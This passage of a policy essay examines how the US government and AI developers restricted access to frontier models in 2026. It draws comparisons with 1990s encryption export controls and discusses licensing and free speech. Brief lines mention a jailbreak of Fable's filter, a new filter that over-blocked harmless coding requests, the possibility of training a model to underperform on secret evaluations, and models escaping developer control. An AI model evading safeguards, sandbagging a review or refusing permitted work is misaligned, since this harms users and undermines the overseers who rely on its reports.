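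On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

### OpenAI's twenty customers

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but limited it to about 20 customers at the government's request. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times said the Trump administration had approved these customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who they were. It had not named any of them publicly, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had chosen the customers or merely seen the list.

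OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but might create unforeseen dangers when combined with other tools. It objected to making this kind of government process the default, saying the process kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who needed them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral.

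Altman drew a useful distinction between testing a model and choosing who can buy it. A government can test a model without knowing who its customers will be, and what it learns helps protect everybody. Choosing customers gives them an advantage over their competitors, so officials need a better reason for it than they do for testing, and people outside government need some way to check that officials aren't rewarding friends.

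OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, Quartz reported.

### What has replaced the June measures

A week later, two people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster CNBC that the administration would decide which companies got future models first. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes a White House official, who said the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that has just watched the government take a competitor's product offline for nearly three weeks may treat a request as an order.

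The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to selected companies, but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from reports and a person familiar with the briefing. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though the person said neither term was clearly defined. During a review of up to 30 days, the government would keep the model in a secure environment and log who used it, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

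Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know the criteria or who the trusted partners were. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. That doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing partners, since publishing them would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

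The administration then turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by the end of January. The promises cover how companies control their models but don't specify who may use them.

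By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were again running their own vetted programmes. They could submit closed models for a federal review that was officially voluntary. The framework is secret, so it is unclear how much officials still influence the choice of early customers.

The US government treats open-weight models more leniently. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House's AI review framework left out American open-weight models, though they might face review if their abilities jumped. HeadTopics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* reports that in November a White House official described the administration's policy on open weights as "strong support". Officials are more worried about Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that they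 had considered making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but had not restricted the Chinese developers.

As a result, the government reviews models that a developer could later switch off, but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once they are published. That makes some sense while American open-weight models are well behind the closed ones, because a review would find little new and would slow companies trying to catch up with China. It would make much less sense for an open-weight model that matched the best closed ones, because a month of testing before publication would be the government's only chance to act.

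### Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

The United States had tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. Until the end of 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Companies could export weak encryption much more easily, usually with a limit of 40 bits on the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion trillion.

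Netscape, the leading browser company, made a version of its browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everybody else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle time on university and research computers to crack a message encrypted with the weaker version in about eight days.

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption because its spies wanted to read foreign messages and its police feared that criminals would use encryption they couldn't break. By the late 1990s these controls had become hard to defend. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so American companies lost business while foreigners could still protect their messages. Online shops also needed strong encryption so that customers would trust them with card numbers. Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread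 abroad. Supporters later printed its source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. The rules did not cover printed books, so volunteers in Europe could legally scan the pages and rebuild the program.

The U.S. government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less strict export rules in 1996. In January 2000, it let companies export most encryption products with keys of any length after a single review. By then it had also lost in court over its export controls on source code.

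The export controls on encryption did damage long after they ended. Many websites kept supporting export-grade encryption for visitors with old browsers. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it on these sites, which included the NSA's, and then read what people sent.

Stamos's complaint about the June directive closely resembles the software industry's in the 1990s. Foreigners who lost access to Fable could turn to Chinese models, so the directive may have done more to drive customers away from American companies than to keep useful tools from attackers. Both the directive and the 1990s restrictions also treated foreign banks the same as foreign criminals.

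AI models that find security flaws differ from encryption in two large ways. First, encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread made most people safer, whereas these models can also help their users break into other people's computers. Second, nobody could recall PGP, but Anthropic switched off Fable, a hosted model, in an evening. Export controls can therefore work far better on hosted models than they did on encryption, though open-weight models are much more like PGP.

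### When the restricted thing is knowledge

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies disagreed about research that could weaken encryption itself. A developer can put a filter in front of a model, but a mathematical idea may fit on a few pages, and people who have understood it can't be made to forget it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a new scheme for the digital signatures that prove who sent a message, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment reposted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at finding such weaknesses at an ideal time. The world was already replacing its older encryption with post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist future quantum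 computers, and a flaw in a new scheme does much less harm if it is found before everybody has adopted the scheme.

The later findings were more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The US standards for post-quantum cryptography do not have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to this type of cryptography by mid-2027.

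The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to go further and suspend their cryptography research, according to the New York Times, as cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which small, defined teams would continue in close coordination with the agency. It also quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger.

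The companies did not announce a pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Their own experience supports this. The two companies had found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and a third could too. But a pause might still have delayed adversaries, especially if the two companies' unreleased models were well ahead of everyone else's. The dispute is partly about the size of that lead, which outsiders can't measure.

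Keeping the method secret also hurts defenders less here than with an ordinary software flaw. A browser's maintainers have to know where a flaw is to fix it, and attackers can use the fix to work out where to look. But a bank can replace an old encryption scheme without knowing how anyone might break it. So on 2 December the NSA could urge everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately while keeping the method secret.

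Even so, rival researchers now know that there is something to find, which may be the most valuable hint they could get. Switching also doesn't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and can decrypt later.

Secrecy also leaves out the academic cryptographers who would normally check such a result. Whitehouse's confirmation helps, because Britain has its own experts. Most countries have to trust the warning without checking it, and some will be wary because the agency giving it also spies on them.

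### Who has been left out

The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June is the clearest case of exclusion by nationality. Anthropic had chosen both American and foreign partners for Project Glasswing, but only some US organisations regained access that day. On 30 June the company was still negotiating over the rest. A bank in Frankfurt runs much the same browsers and operating systems as one in New York, so under these rules it would have faced the same attacks without Mythos 5 to help.

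Foreign governments could not plan around the new framework either, because in August it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Excluding allies can also hurt the country that excludes them, because attacks cross borders easily. The 2017 NotPetya attack started with a Ukrainian accounting program and paralysed companies around the world, including American ones.

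Inside the United States, the main divide in access is between large organisations and small ones. By June, Glasswing had added about 150 organisations to its original 50 or so, according to the Center for AI Safety. The country has roughly 4,000 community banks and 50,000 community water systems. The June executive order directed officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. That is sensible, though a water company with one part-time computer technician may need more staff before it needs a better model.

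Volunteer software maintainers can be denied access to a restricted model and still be overworked by the reports it produces. Without access, they can't use the model to check whether a report is a false alarm, as many reports sent to cURL were, or to draft a repair.

When access is restricted, independent researchers can't check what governments and companies tell them. While Fable was switched off, nobody outside the government and its partners could test whether Anthropic or the administration was right about the jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that, days after the executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI did publish assessments of Chinese models later that summer, but these didn't help anyone evaluate American models.

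There is less evidence about poorer countries. Some programmes exclude them outright, as OpenAI did when it launched its biology model for US organisations only. Other conditions, such as having an established security team, apply to applicants everywhere but are harder to meet in a poor country. A small country's cybersecurity agency might also be unable to afford a search like the $1.2 million one OpenAI ran on Linux, which a large American bank could easily pay for. Developers could show how serious the problem is by publishing the number of applications and approvals from each country.

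### Spreading use and spreading control

Critics of restricted access fear that it will make powerful organisations more powerful. A company with early access can repair its products before its competitors know they have a problem. A government that controls access can reward companies that please it and keep the best tools for its own spies. Smaller AI developers told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

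Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to it, but not necessarily a say in decisions about it. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes several meanings of the term, including wider use of AI and wider control over decisions about it. Z.ai greatly widened use when it published GLM-5.3, but one company made a decision that affected everybody's security, and people who might suffer from the resulting attacks had no vote. A legislature that restricted a model after a public debate would narrow its use but spread control over the decision.

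On this view, the June directive did badly on both counts. It took a model away from hundreds of millions of people, and a few officials made the decision in secret.

Use and control partly overlap. A hospital with its own copy of a model has some control that no committee could give it, because nobody can take the copy away. National elections are also an imperfect way to share control over a technology that crosses borders, since a Kenyan bank would have no say in even a perfectly democratic American law.

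The argument for distributing a model widely gets weaker as the model gets more dangerous. Many people benefit from a model that helps them write letters or check contracts, and its mistakes are usually small. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, giving everyone a copy would also spread the power to do harm, and the victims would have even less control over their lives.

### Published criteria, appeals and subsidies

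Access can be widened without lifting restrictions altogether. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, lets approved researchers anywhere in the world apply to use it. It publishes its criteria, lists approved projects and charges researchers from poorer countries less. Researchers normally analyse the data on the charity's own online platform, which is a form of hosted access. The data are much less dangerous than a hacking model, but the example shows that people can be vetted without needing the right contacts.

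Published criteria would help attackers write convincing applications. A developer can limit this by publishing what applicants must prove but not how it detects fraud, much as banks do with loans.

The simple model of vetting gives a rough idea of what appeals are worth. In its basic example, vetting turned away nine malicious applicants and about 100,000 legitimate ones, who each lost $1,000 of benefit. Suppose they all appealed, each appeal cost $200, and reviewers admitted half of the legitimate applicants and one of the malicious ones. The appeals would cost $20 million and restore $50 million of benefit. They would be worthwhile unless the additional malicious user added more than $30 million of expected harm.

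Appeals are therefore worth offering for moderately dangerous tools, but not for those that could cause a catastrophe. The people who review an appeal should be independent of those who made the first decision, especially when the developer competes with the applicant.

A volunteer who passes every check may still be unable to pay, which is the problem subsidies address. A developer or government could provide free use, but it could also withdraw it from critics. Alternatively, an open-source foundation or a national cybersecurity agency could run the model for hundreds of small projects and send them the flaws it has confirmed, with proposed repairs. The projects would get most of the benefit, and the developer would have one more account to monitor instead of hundreds. This would not help a researcher who wants to study the model itself.

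### Licensing proposals and free speech

Several proposals in the United States would involve outside evaluators or a civilian agency. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require independent evaluations of the most capable models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bond issuers paid credit rating agencies in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave many bad mortgage bonds their top rating. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, so it would be safer for a public body to assign the evaluators.

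Under a draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to stop a model if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can question.

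The proposals mainly address whether a model is safe enough to release. None of their reported provisions would let a security researcher who is denied access appeal the decision. A licensing body could both judge models and choose who may use them, but choosing users would require far more staff, since there are only a few leading models and potentially millions of applicants.

Any American licensing law would also have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require permission before publishing. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which involved a state board that had to approve films, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to block a film, and bear the burden of proof.

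The mathematician Daniel Bernstein used this principle against the encryption controls. When he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

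It is unsettled whether model weights are protected as speech, as source code is. The argument for protecting weights is weaker because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code. Even for source code, courts have let the government regulate what a program does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the code was speech.

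A rule about who may use a hosted model is probably easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because it regulates a service. But users could argue that the rule restricts their right to receive information. In 2025, a federal judge in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case.

A law against publishing a cryptographic discovery would face the strictest legal test, because a mathematical proof is plainly speech. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after others published much of the same information. This may help explain why the NSA asked for a pause in December 2026 instead of ordering one.

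Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the Freedman rules than the June directive was, because it would require the government to convince a judge. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the case against Fable would have failed. A hearing would take longer than a letter, but American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency.
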